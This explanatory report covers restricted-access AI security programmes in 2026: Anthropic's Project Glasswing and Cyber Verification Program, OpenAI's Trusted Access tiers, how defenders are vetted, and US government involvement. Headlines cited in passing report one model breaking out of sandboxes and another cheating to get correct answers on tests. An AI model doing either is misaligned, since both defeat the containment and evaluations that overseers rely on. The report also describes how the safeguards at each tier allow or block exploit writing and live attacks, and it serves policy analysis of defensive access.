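# Who controls access to powerful AI security tools, and who may see what they find

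## What restricted-access AI security programmes are and what has to be decided

In a restricted-access AI security programme, an AI developer gives a powerful model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to approved users for defensive security work. The main examples date from 2026, when AI models became good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that some developers hesitated to release them to everyone. The US company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April of that year around its model Claude Mythos Preview, and its competitor OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Both are based on differential access, the idea that defenders should get more capable tools than other users, or get them earlier, so they can fix software before attackers catch up.

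A developer or a government must decide which organisations count as defenders and get access, what happens to the flaws they find, and who makes the final decision when a company, a volunteer programmer and a ministry disagree. Security researchers argued about when to publish a flaw long before AI models could find one. The difference now is that a private company controls the most productive tool for finding flaws.

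### From discovery to an installed patch

Software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash a server, read private files or take over a machine. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability. An exploit is a working way to use it, often a short program or a carefully malformed piece of data. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes between discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, both of which an attack needs. Discovery might mean reading code for a line that lets data spill out of its allotted memory. Exploit development means working out exactly which input corrupts that memory so that the program crashes or runs the attacker's code.

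For defenders, the work starts when someone discovers a vulnerability. It is called a zero-day if the people responsible for the software do not yet know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. The next step is triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether somebody has already reported it. The finder then writes privately to the maintainer, the person or group responsible for the software. Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, are often volunteers. The maintainer reproduces the problem, then writes, tests and releases a patch. Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw may agree to an embargo, a promise to keep it secret until a set date.

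A flaw usually gets an identifier when it is published, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. The most common is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2026-11645 for a flaw in Google's Chrome browser. GitHub, a code-hosting service, issues its own identifiers, which begin with GHSA (GitHub Security Advisory), and one flaw can have both. Nobody is protected until the people who run the software install the patch, which may happen overnight on a phone but take months on a hospital machine, or never happen there at all.

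Willison (2026) traced one real flaw along this path in a post on his software blog, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had described a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. A couple of pieces of data sent over the network could crash any OpenBSD server. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it. Willison found what appears to be the repair on the project's public list of corrections, dated 25 March 2026, thirteen days before Anthropic announced the model. The patch makes the system ignore a certain kind of malformed network packet, and the code around it is 27 years old.

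### Why one finding serves both sides

Anyone, including Willison, could read that patch. A patch to open-source code shows attackers where the flaw was, and every machine without the update still has it. AI models make it faster to turn that information into an attack. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic researcher gave a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai public information about two known flaws, one of them the Chrome flaw above. The model combined them into an exploit. The job took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model work, and cost $20.40.

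Here, a finding is a suspected or confirmed flaw that an AI model has reported, together with the details needed to reproduce it. Findings are especially sensitive before a patch exists, because the maintainer needs those details to confirm the flaw and test the repair, and an attacker could use the same details to exploit it. Removing them from the report would leave the maintainer with an unsupported claim to check by hand, and maintainers are short-staffed. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer project curl, as saying that he was spending hours a day on security reports, many of them really good.

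A developer also cannot cleanly remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models, in part because it is so good at building exploits, and a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. The skill that makes the model dangerous therefore also makes its reports worth a volunteer's time to review.

The size of the jump depends on which skill is measured. In Anthropic's own test on flaws in the Firefox browser, its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports independent tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a step up over previous models, with significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps.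 Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on discovery is less clear. Epoch AI counted serious CVEs at 21 notable organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for extensive searching in those months, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. If Epoch AI is right, a defender outside the programme can still find plenty of flaws with ordinary models, and mainly lacks a quick way to prove which ones matter.

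### The launch of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported the same day that the company had no plan to release the model generally, though it eventually wanted to deploy models of the same class at scale once it had new safeguards. To show why misuse was a serious concern, she cited Anthropic's disclosure the previous year that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents, with little human direction, to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world.

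Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, chosen at that stage mainly because they build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits matter because the model is expensive, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent in and $125 per million returned.

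That is 25 times as much for running the model as for the organisations that look after open-source security. The ratio looks lopsided because two months later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. By its own count, its partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Many partners also use the model to write patches, so some of the credits pay for repair, but a volunteer still has to read each patch and decide whether to trust it.

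### One flaw, three decisions

A restricted-access AI security programme involves deciding who may use the model, who may see its findings, and who has authority over both. These decisions are easy to confuse because the developer seems to make them all at once on launch day, but the differences become clear as soon as the model finds a flaw in somebody else's code.

Suppose a small open-source library that decodes images has such a flaw. A malformed picture makes the library write past the end of its memory, and a skilled attacker could use that to run code on any device that opens the picture. As is common with open-source software, two volunteers maintain the library, while a browser company, a phone manufacturer and a hospital-scanner maker all ship it in their products.

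The first decision is who may use the tool. If the AI developer admits only the browser company, the company's engineers scan everything they ship, including the library, and the model reports the flaw. The company can then protect its users at once. But the scanner firm doesn't know that its product has the same flaw, and the volunteers, who could repair it for everybody, don't know about it either. Admitting the volunteers would help every product that uses the library, provided they have time to do the work. Admitting the scanner firm and thousands of firms like it would spread the benefit further, but each new account is one more that an attacker can steal or a dishonest employee can misuse. Either could use the model to write exploits against everybody who depends on the library. If the developer admits nobody, the advantage goes to whoever finds the flaw first with some other tool.

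Who may use the model and who may see its findings are separate decisions. The browser company now has a finding about code it does not own. It could patch its own copy and tell nobody, but the phones and scanners would remain vulnerable. If the browser's code is public, the patch would also show attackers where to look. The company could instead tell the volunteers, who can fix the library at its source, though the safety of every product would then depend on two people's inboxes for some weeks. The volunteers might tell the phone manufacturer under embargo so that its update is ready on publication day. The scanner firm is so obscure that nobody thinks to tell it, so it learns of the flaw when attackers do. A longer list of recipients would have included it, but would also have made a leak more likely. Immediate publication would let hospitals disconnect their scanners but give attackers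 a flaw with no patch, so finders usually accept a period of secrecy, typically 90 days. A government agency might also ask for the finding. It could warn the hospitals, but it might also employ hackers who want to use the flaw.

Suppose these parties disagree. The volunteers want another month, the browser company has seen signs of an attack and wants to publish, and the agency wants everyone to wait for the hospitals. If a rule in the AI developer's contract sets the date, participants get a quick and predictable answer, but it also affects hospitals that never signed the contract. If the volunteers decide, the choice falls to the people who know the code best, but they may never have heard of the scanners. A government can weigh the needs of hospitals against those of phone users and enforce its decision at home, but it has less power abroad, and its intelligence services may benefit from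 delay.

Control over access can also shift from a company to a government. Anthropic chooses its own participants, but the company has announced that the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A defender could lose access to a model this way halfway through a repair.

### A restriction with an expected end

Anthropic treats the restriction as temporary because it expects other companies to catch up. On 2 June 2026, it wrote that many other AI companies would have models with comparable security skills, which it calls Mythos-class models, within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Defenders without access would then face attackers using such models, so Anthropic said it was working towards general release with safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

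Read literally, the forecast is about *many* companies and falls due between 2 December 2026 and 2 June 2027. The first rivals arrived sooner. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. (Epoch AI had placed the ordinary GPT-5.5 clearly behind Mythos Preview at exploit development, so this parity belongs to the specialised version.)

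The harder case is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it privately and modify it, and no developer can withdraw it. Z.ai began with a restricted programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted that such models would arrive, so its claim needs checking. Its main result is still striking. Kumari reports that, on a test of exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

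Outside measurements are less generous:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose estimate Kumari also relays, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier. Counted back from August, that is roughly when Mythos Preview appeared.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index and got a longer lag, which would place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.
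- Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the firm's best result for an open-weight model, and still a minority of the scenarios.

A lag of about this size was to be expected. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that earlier open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and described the gap as the time defenders have to prepare. A November test by an Israeli security vendor suggests a smaller gap on one kind of task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model matched or beat five closed models at finding flaws planted in web applications. The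 vendor tested no Anthropic model, so the result doesn't show much about how either model compares with Mythos.

By late November 2026, the forecast had come true early for one or two companies, depending on the test, but the public evidence did not yet show that it had come true for "many". Releases without safeguards had not become the norm either. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, 17 November) reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their recent models after the Chinese government proposed export restrictions.

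Anthropic has only partly lifted its own restriction. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that in June, two months after Project Glasswing began, the company released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards. By November the successors were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable is broadly available but blocks requests for tasks such as exploit generation, while organisations that want Mythos must apply for verification or, if they are enterprise customers, use it through Anthropic's code-scanning product.

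## How AI developers choose which defenders get access

Anthropic and OpenAI began 2026 with nearly opposite ways of choosing defenders. Anthropic invited organisations whose software would do great harm if attackers broke into it. OpenAI took applications, checked applicants' identities, and lifted more of the model's restrictions for those who proved more about themselves and their work. Each company has since adopted parts of the other's approach, and by the autumn both were sorting applicants into tiers.

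### Invitation by potential damage

Anthropic selects participants for Project Glasswing first by the software they are responsible for. It invited the first members and let open-source maintainers apply through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that other organisations had spent two months pressing Anthropic for access.

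That month Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so. Futurism reported that White House officials had opposed an earlier plan to add about 70. When Anthropic announced the expansion, it said it had considered how bad a successful attack on each candidate's code would be. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also added organisations from industries that had few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the newcomers were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code other organisations run. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

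An estimate like this favours suppliers over users. A company that makes pump controllers for thousands of waterworks could reach 100 million people, but a utility that runs those pumps for one county could not, even though an attack there might leave the whole county without clean water. If access is scarce, favouring suppliers is sensible because one repair at the supplier helps every customer who installs it. But outsiders cannot check how well Anthropic applied its test. Anthropic did not explain the estimate in its announcement, and it declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the choice. As Axios pointed out, selective access lets both companies make money from models with strong hacking skills while trying to keep those skills from attackers.

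Most of the vulnerabilities reported so far were in code whose owners were in the programme. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July, and that Anthropic's scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from many security departments and the second from one company's scanning. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* notes that the larger figure also comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

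### Verification of identity

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the need for Trusted Access with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might send before repairing the code or an attacker might send before breaking in. Because the wording is the same, a filter strict enough to stop the attacker also stops the programmer. OpenAI's idea was that it could relax the filter if it knew who was asking.

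Defenders can join OpenAI's programme in two ways, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Individuals verify their identity on a web page, while companies ask their OpenAI representative for team access. Both then get models that block less security work. Anyone who needs more can apply for a higher tier with further proof that they are a defender. In April, when Glasswing had about 50 members, OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

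OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises "clear, objective criteria" for deciding who gets access. The main criteria are identity verification and know-your-customer checks, similar to those a bank runs on a new client. OpenAI wants to automate more of the process over time. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

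OpenAI still selected some users itself when it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber that month. It had trained the model to refuse fewer security requests, and offered it first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. An identity check can confirm who an applicant is and what job they have, but not what they will do with an exploit, so the company has to rely more on its staff's judgement when a model refuses less.

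By May the programme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

- **GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards** is for general work and programming, and needs no vetting.
- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber** is for verified defenders. It helps them review code, triage vulnerabilities, analyse malware and test patches. It still blocks password theft, hiding inside a network, deploying malware and attacks on other people's systems.
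- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** went out as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, under stronger verification. It also helps with penetration testing and red teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the standard model refused and offered harmless alternatives, such as a tool that checks which version is installed. At the middle level, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined when the user then asked it to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted that request too, built the attack and showed that it worked on a local test service.

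Approved users of GPT-5.5-Cyber mostly gain permission to do more. OpenAI said it had trained the first preview mainly to be more permissive, and had not meant it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

### How the two methods converged

As its models grew stronger, OpenAI became more selective about who got them first. In August it split Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity programme, into two tiers and announced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The Blue tier is for ordinary defensive work, and the Red tier is for offensive testing with advanced or unreleased models.

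The next model, GPT-6 Astra, came in September. OpenAI judged that it had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold, meaning that under the right circumstances it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that a limited group of Daybreak participants got Astra first, paying ChatGPT users complained, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within hours for the messy rollout.

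In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI says the new model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. The general-purpose model therefore refuses some security tasks it can do, and OpenAI gives a specialised version to people it has vetted.

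Anthropic moved towards open applications. Its Cyber Verification Program already let vetted security teams use its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. In October it combined this program with Glasswing. Under the new terms in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), approved users can also get Mythos 5.1. The public counterpart, Fable 5.1, still blocks most cyber work.

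Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
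| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A user's access tier makes a large difference to what they can do. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated multi-stage attacks, five times each, under the safeguards for different tiers. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no special access. Under Defense Access, they interrupted 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model completed 34. The tests measured only attacks, which Defense Access is supposed to hinder, so they don't show how often the safeguards interfere with honest defensive work.

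For Red Team Access, Anthropic has published the sort of criteria that OpenAI promised in April. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw that received a CVE number. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work. Anthropic may still refuse a firm that meets these criteria. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists other grounds for refusal that require judgement, such as the chance that somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access, or a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law-enforcement agencies.

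Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use. New applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids, and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. An organisation that Anthropic invited because its code mattered can therefore hold the least restricted tier without making that case.

### Matching the model to the defender

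Researchers worked out a general method for these decisions in June 2025, before either company's programme existed. In their framework for differential access, the developer first scores the model's skill in each area of security from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the level of a well-resourced state). A score of 3 corresponds to a practitioner with 3 to 10 years of experience. The model is then treated according to its highest score, so one that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is treated as a 5.

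Next, the developer sets a goal. "Reduce security flaws in open-source software" leaves a long list of candidates, while a plan to catch flaws as programmers write new code points to the developers themselves and the makers of their tools. The developer then assesses each candidate on two scales:

- **Maturity** covers how well the organisation protects itself and whether it has the staff and systems to use the model.
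- **Criticality** covers how much others would suffer if attackers disrupted it, either because they run its software or because it provides something essential, such as electricity.

The model's capability and the candidates' scores suggest one of three approaches. Under *Promote Access*, the developer distributes the model widely and helps defenders adopt it, which suits capabilities with little potential for misuse. *Manage Access* gives users different levels of access. For example, a major maker of operating systems might get the full model, while an independent researcher might be allowed to use it to write an exploit that proves a flaw exists, but not to plan an attack on a named target. *Deny by Default* restricts the model to a few defenders, which suits capabilities that would give a criminal group the power of a state. The approaches form a continuum, and a developer can mix them.

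The framework gives top priority to organisations that score high on both criticality and maturity, such as Apple or Microsoft, and to critical ones with low maturity, such as many energy and water companies. Skilled but less critical users, such as security researchers, come next. But a developer is supposed to admit only defenders who meet a baseline for security and for the capacity to use the tool, and many critical organisations count as low-maturity because they lack that capacity. These organisations need help to reach the baseline before they can benefit from their priority.

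In these terms, Glasswing at its launch was close to Deny by Default. Trusted Access for Cyber and the Cyber Verification Program are forms of Manage Access. Free scans, credits and the general release of a model with safeguards fit under Promote Access.

### A bank, a water utility and a lone maintainer

Suppose three defenders want access to the same powerful model. The first is a bank with millions of customers and its own team of testers. The second is a rural water utility that serves a few thousand homes, has one employee looking after its computers, and runs its pumps on software bought from a vendor. The third is a programmer who spends evenings maintaining a small compression library used in browsers and phones all over the world.

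Under Deny by Default, the bank has a good chance of getting access. JPMorganChase was among Glasswing's launch partners, and a large bank has both the importance and the staff to justify a place. The utility does not get access, though its pump vendor might. Alternatively, a trusted operator could use the model to attack the utility's network with permission, then give the utility a list of weaknesses without sharing the model itself. The maintainer is a harder case because the library may be as critical as anything the bank runs, but there is no security department for the developer to assess. The maintainer might get access through a scheme for open-source projects. Otherwise, they depend on someone with access to scan the library for them.

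Manage Access lets all three apply. Under Anthropic's rules, the bank could put most of its security staff on Defense Access and up to 75 testers on Red Team Access. To qualify for Red Team Access, it could submit proof of its testers' skills along with either a security certificate or evidence that it has paid outsiders for bug reports for at least a year. A few people might get Specialized Access if they are authorised to attack the systems that move money between banks.

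The utility could apply for Defense Access as an operator of critical infrastructure. Its employee would first have to tighten login security, and could then use the model to investigate alerts or suspicious files. But the utility does not own the code that runs its pumps, so it may have nothing to scan. Even if the model finds a dangerous setting, the same employee has to work out whether changing it would interrupt the water supply.

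The maintainer could apply with a passport and a phone, and should hear back in about two days. But exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals, so the maintainer may be blocked while checking a report. OpenAI seems less restrictive, since its model wrote an exploit for a verified user at the middle access level in the React example. However, that was a single case OpenAI chose to publish, and it has since reorganised its tiers.

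Under Promote Access, all three get the model, and so do attackers. The bank starts using it immediately. The maintainer can scan the library before every release, but will also receive more reports from strangers who have scanned it. The utility gains little without outside help.

### Whether this shuts out the weakest defenders

The main objection to selection by maturity, as the utility's position illustrates, is that it gives the best tools to the organisations that are already best protected. Attackers have no reason to target those organisations first. Schools, hospitals and waterworks are attractive targets because they hold valuable data or provide essential services, often with little money for security. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had room for only about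 200.

Developers still have a good reason to be cautious. If the utility's employees share one password, anyone who steals it can also use the model. Direct access could then make the utility's neighbours less safe without helping the utility much. The more important question is whether weak defenders can benefit from the model without direct access.

A utility can benefit through its suppliers. If its pump vendor finds and repairs a flaw, the utility needs only to install the update. This is the strongest argument for choosing vendors first. It fails when the utility runs equipment the vendor no longer supports, or when the weakness is a setting the utility chose.

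A managed service can address those local problems. Under Anthropic's rules, an approved security firm can have its own staff run the model on a customer's systems. The customer receives a reviewed report or a patch and never sends the model a prompt. The utility needs no in-house expertise to get a result, but it must pay the firm, and the firm needs separate permission from Anthropic for each service it offers.

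Security products can spread the benefit further. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the greatest danger, because a malicious user can steer the model. A product that returns only a patch or an alert gives that user much less to work with. In August the company therefore started putting Mythos 5 into its partners' tools and its own code scanner, Claude Security. The scanner was open only to customers on enterprise plans, which a lone maintainer is unlikely to have. In October Anthropic was still only collecting expressions of interest from outside companies that wanted to build such products under its verification programme. By early December it was taking applications, but only for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

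Public models cover part of the remaining need. Anthropic lets anyone use its generally available models to review code, look for flaws in their own source code, patch known problems and sort security alerts. Given Epoch AI's findings on older models, these public models are a better substitute than they may seem, except when a defender has to prove that a flaw is exploitable, because they tend to block that work.

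The companies also offer direct help. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program that sends engineers as well as models to organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport. At the same time, it launched free, regular scans for open-source projects and conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. In August it had promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative for professionals who protect critical infrastructure. Credits pay for the use of models, but the utility's scarcest resource is its one employee's time, and sending engineers addresses that shortage more directly.

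These replies answer much of the objection for the utility, which would struggle to use an unrestricted model anyway and can get many of the benefits through other organisations. They are less convincing for skilled people who work alone. An independent researcher may know more about exploits than most corporate security teams, but Anthropic offers individuals only its lowest tier. The Vanguard USA reports a similar complaint from some researchers, who say the limits of OpenAI's Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The 2025 framework treats such researchers as mature defenders who can protect many others. Current programmes restrict their access because an institution is easier to verify and supervise than a person.

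### Conditions after admission

Choosing organisations carefully does not guarantee that only approved people use the model. Futurism reported that within weeks of Glasswing's launch, Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos. That alone does not show that Anthropic chose the wrong partners, since a company can pass every check and still lose a password or give a login to the wrong contractor.

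Account rules deal with part of that risk. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires a second proof of identity at login and makes organisations replace API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it requires phishing-resistant login and no longer accepts long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks on users. If a company on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its approved number of users, all its teams there lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

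OpenAI has similar rules. Since June, individuals who use its most permissive models have had to turn on extra account security, while organisations can instead attest that their login system resists phishing. Anthropic also relies on attestation. Its software can enforce how long a key lasts, but the company largely takes the applicant's word on background checks.

If the bank hires outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply for its own approval. The bank can add people to Red Team Access only if they belong to the team named in its application. An approved firm that serves customers without separate permission can lose its place in the programme. These rules make it more likely that Anthropic has checked the people using the tools, but they depend on companies knowing who uses their accounts.

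Developers also monitor how their models are used, to catch misuse that the other rules miss. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and its staff may review activity that automated systems flag. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit arrangements under which it keeps no data from its more permissive models, especially when customers reach those models through another company's platform. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added more frequent check-ins between the model and OpenAI during high-risk work.

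Data retention is awkward for careful defenders, because the retained data may describe unpatched flaws. Anthropic exempts some organisations that already have a no-retention arrangement for Fable or Mythos. It also plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation that applies for Specialized Access.

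## How the United States government gained a say over access

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, no US law or executive order gave officials a role in choosing its members. By October, officials were reviewing every organisation that applied for Anthropic's least restricted tier. In the months between, the Trump administration put private pressure on the company, set up a voluntary review of powerful models, and used export-control law to cut off access to two of them. After the cutoff, a developer would have found it harder to treat the review as optional.

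### The April objection

Later in April, Anthropic planned to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies. The White House objected because of concerns about security and computing capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors and feared that extra users could limit the government's own access. Anthropic disputed the claim about its capacity.

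The White House had no licensing power, but Anthropic had reason to listen to its objection because the Pentagon had already classified the company as a supply-chain risk, and the White House was looking for ways to keep working with it anyway. The objection did not restrain Anthropic for long. Its June expansion was twice the size of the one officials had opposed.

The episode put the White House in two roles. It was responsible for national security, so it had reason to keep a dangerous model from spreading. It was also a customer, and a customer worried about capacity wants fewer other customers, however careful they are. A pump manufacturer left off the list in April could not have known which concern was the reason.

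Government agencies were not guaranteed access either. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and helps protect military networks, already had Mythos, but in June other federal agencies were still complaining that they had no guidance on how to get it. The executive order that President Trump signed that month gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 30 days to issue guidance to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals get suitable tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a memorandum, signed three days after the order, in which Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

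### Section 3 of the June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had pulled an earlier draft in May, hours before the planned signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American firms competing with China, according to the legal website Just Security. Earlier drafts allowed up to 90 days of government review, according to reports cited by the law firm Pillsbury, but the signed order allows 30.

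Section 3 covers access to new models. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a process that works roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The NSA director decides whether it crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others.
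3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will have early access, so that these partners can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", rather than to the public. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before general release. A small firm that has to wait for general release could therefore wait much longer than a bank on the list, which would wait up to 30 days.

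All of this is voluntary. Trump relied on his general authority under the Constitution and the laws, without naming a statute. The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A separate article in Just Security argued that he had little choice, because a compulsory review would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt without either.

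The order left the most contentious choices to officials. It sets no criteria for selecting trusted partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman pointed out, and defines a covered frontier model only by a threshold that officials were to set. That threshold is classified, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warned that the government could therefore widen or narrow its review without telling the public, and might use the review period to win concessions from developers.

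The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, also raised security concerns about the reviews. A major developer could decline to take part, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. If the reviews succeed, federal computers will hold sensitive details about the most powerful models, which will make those computers more attractive to attackers.

The order also spread authority over access across several departments:

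| Body | Main powers over access |
|---|---|
| NSA | Its director decides which models are covered. It also helps design the benchmark and the framework. |
| Treasury Department | Helps design the benchmark and the framework, and leads a new clearinghouse for findings. |
| CISA | Helps design the benchmark and the framework, and helps civilian agencies, states and infrastructure operators get tools. |
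| Commerce Department | Advises on Section 3 through its standards institute, NIST. Separately, it controls exports. |
| White House offices | The chief of staff, the National Cyber Director and the science adviser take part in consultations. |

Section 3 of Trump's order gives the Commerce Department only an advisory role. But ten days after he signed it, long before the NSA's benchmark was due, the department used its separate power over exports.

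### The directive of 12 June

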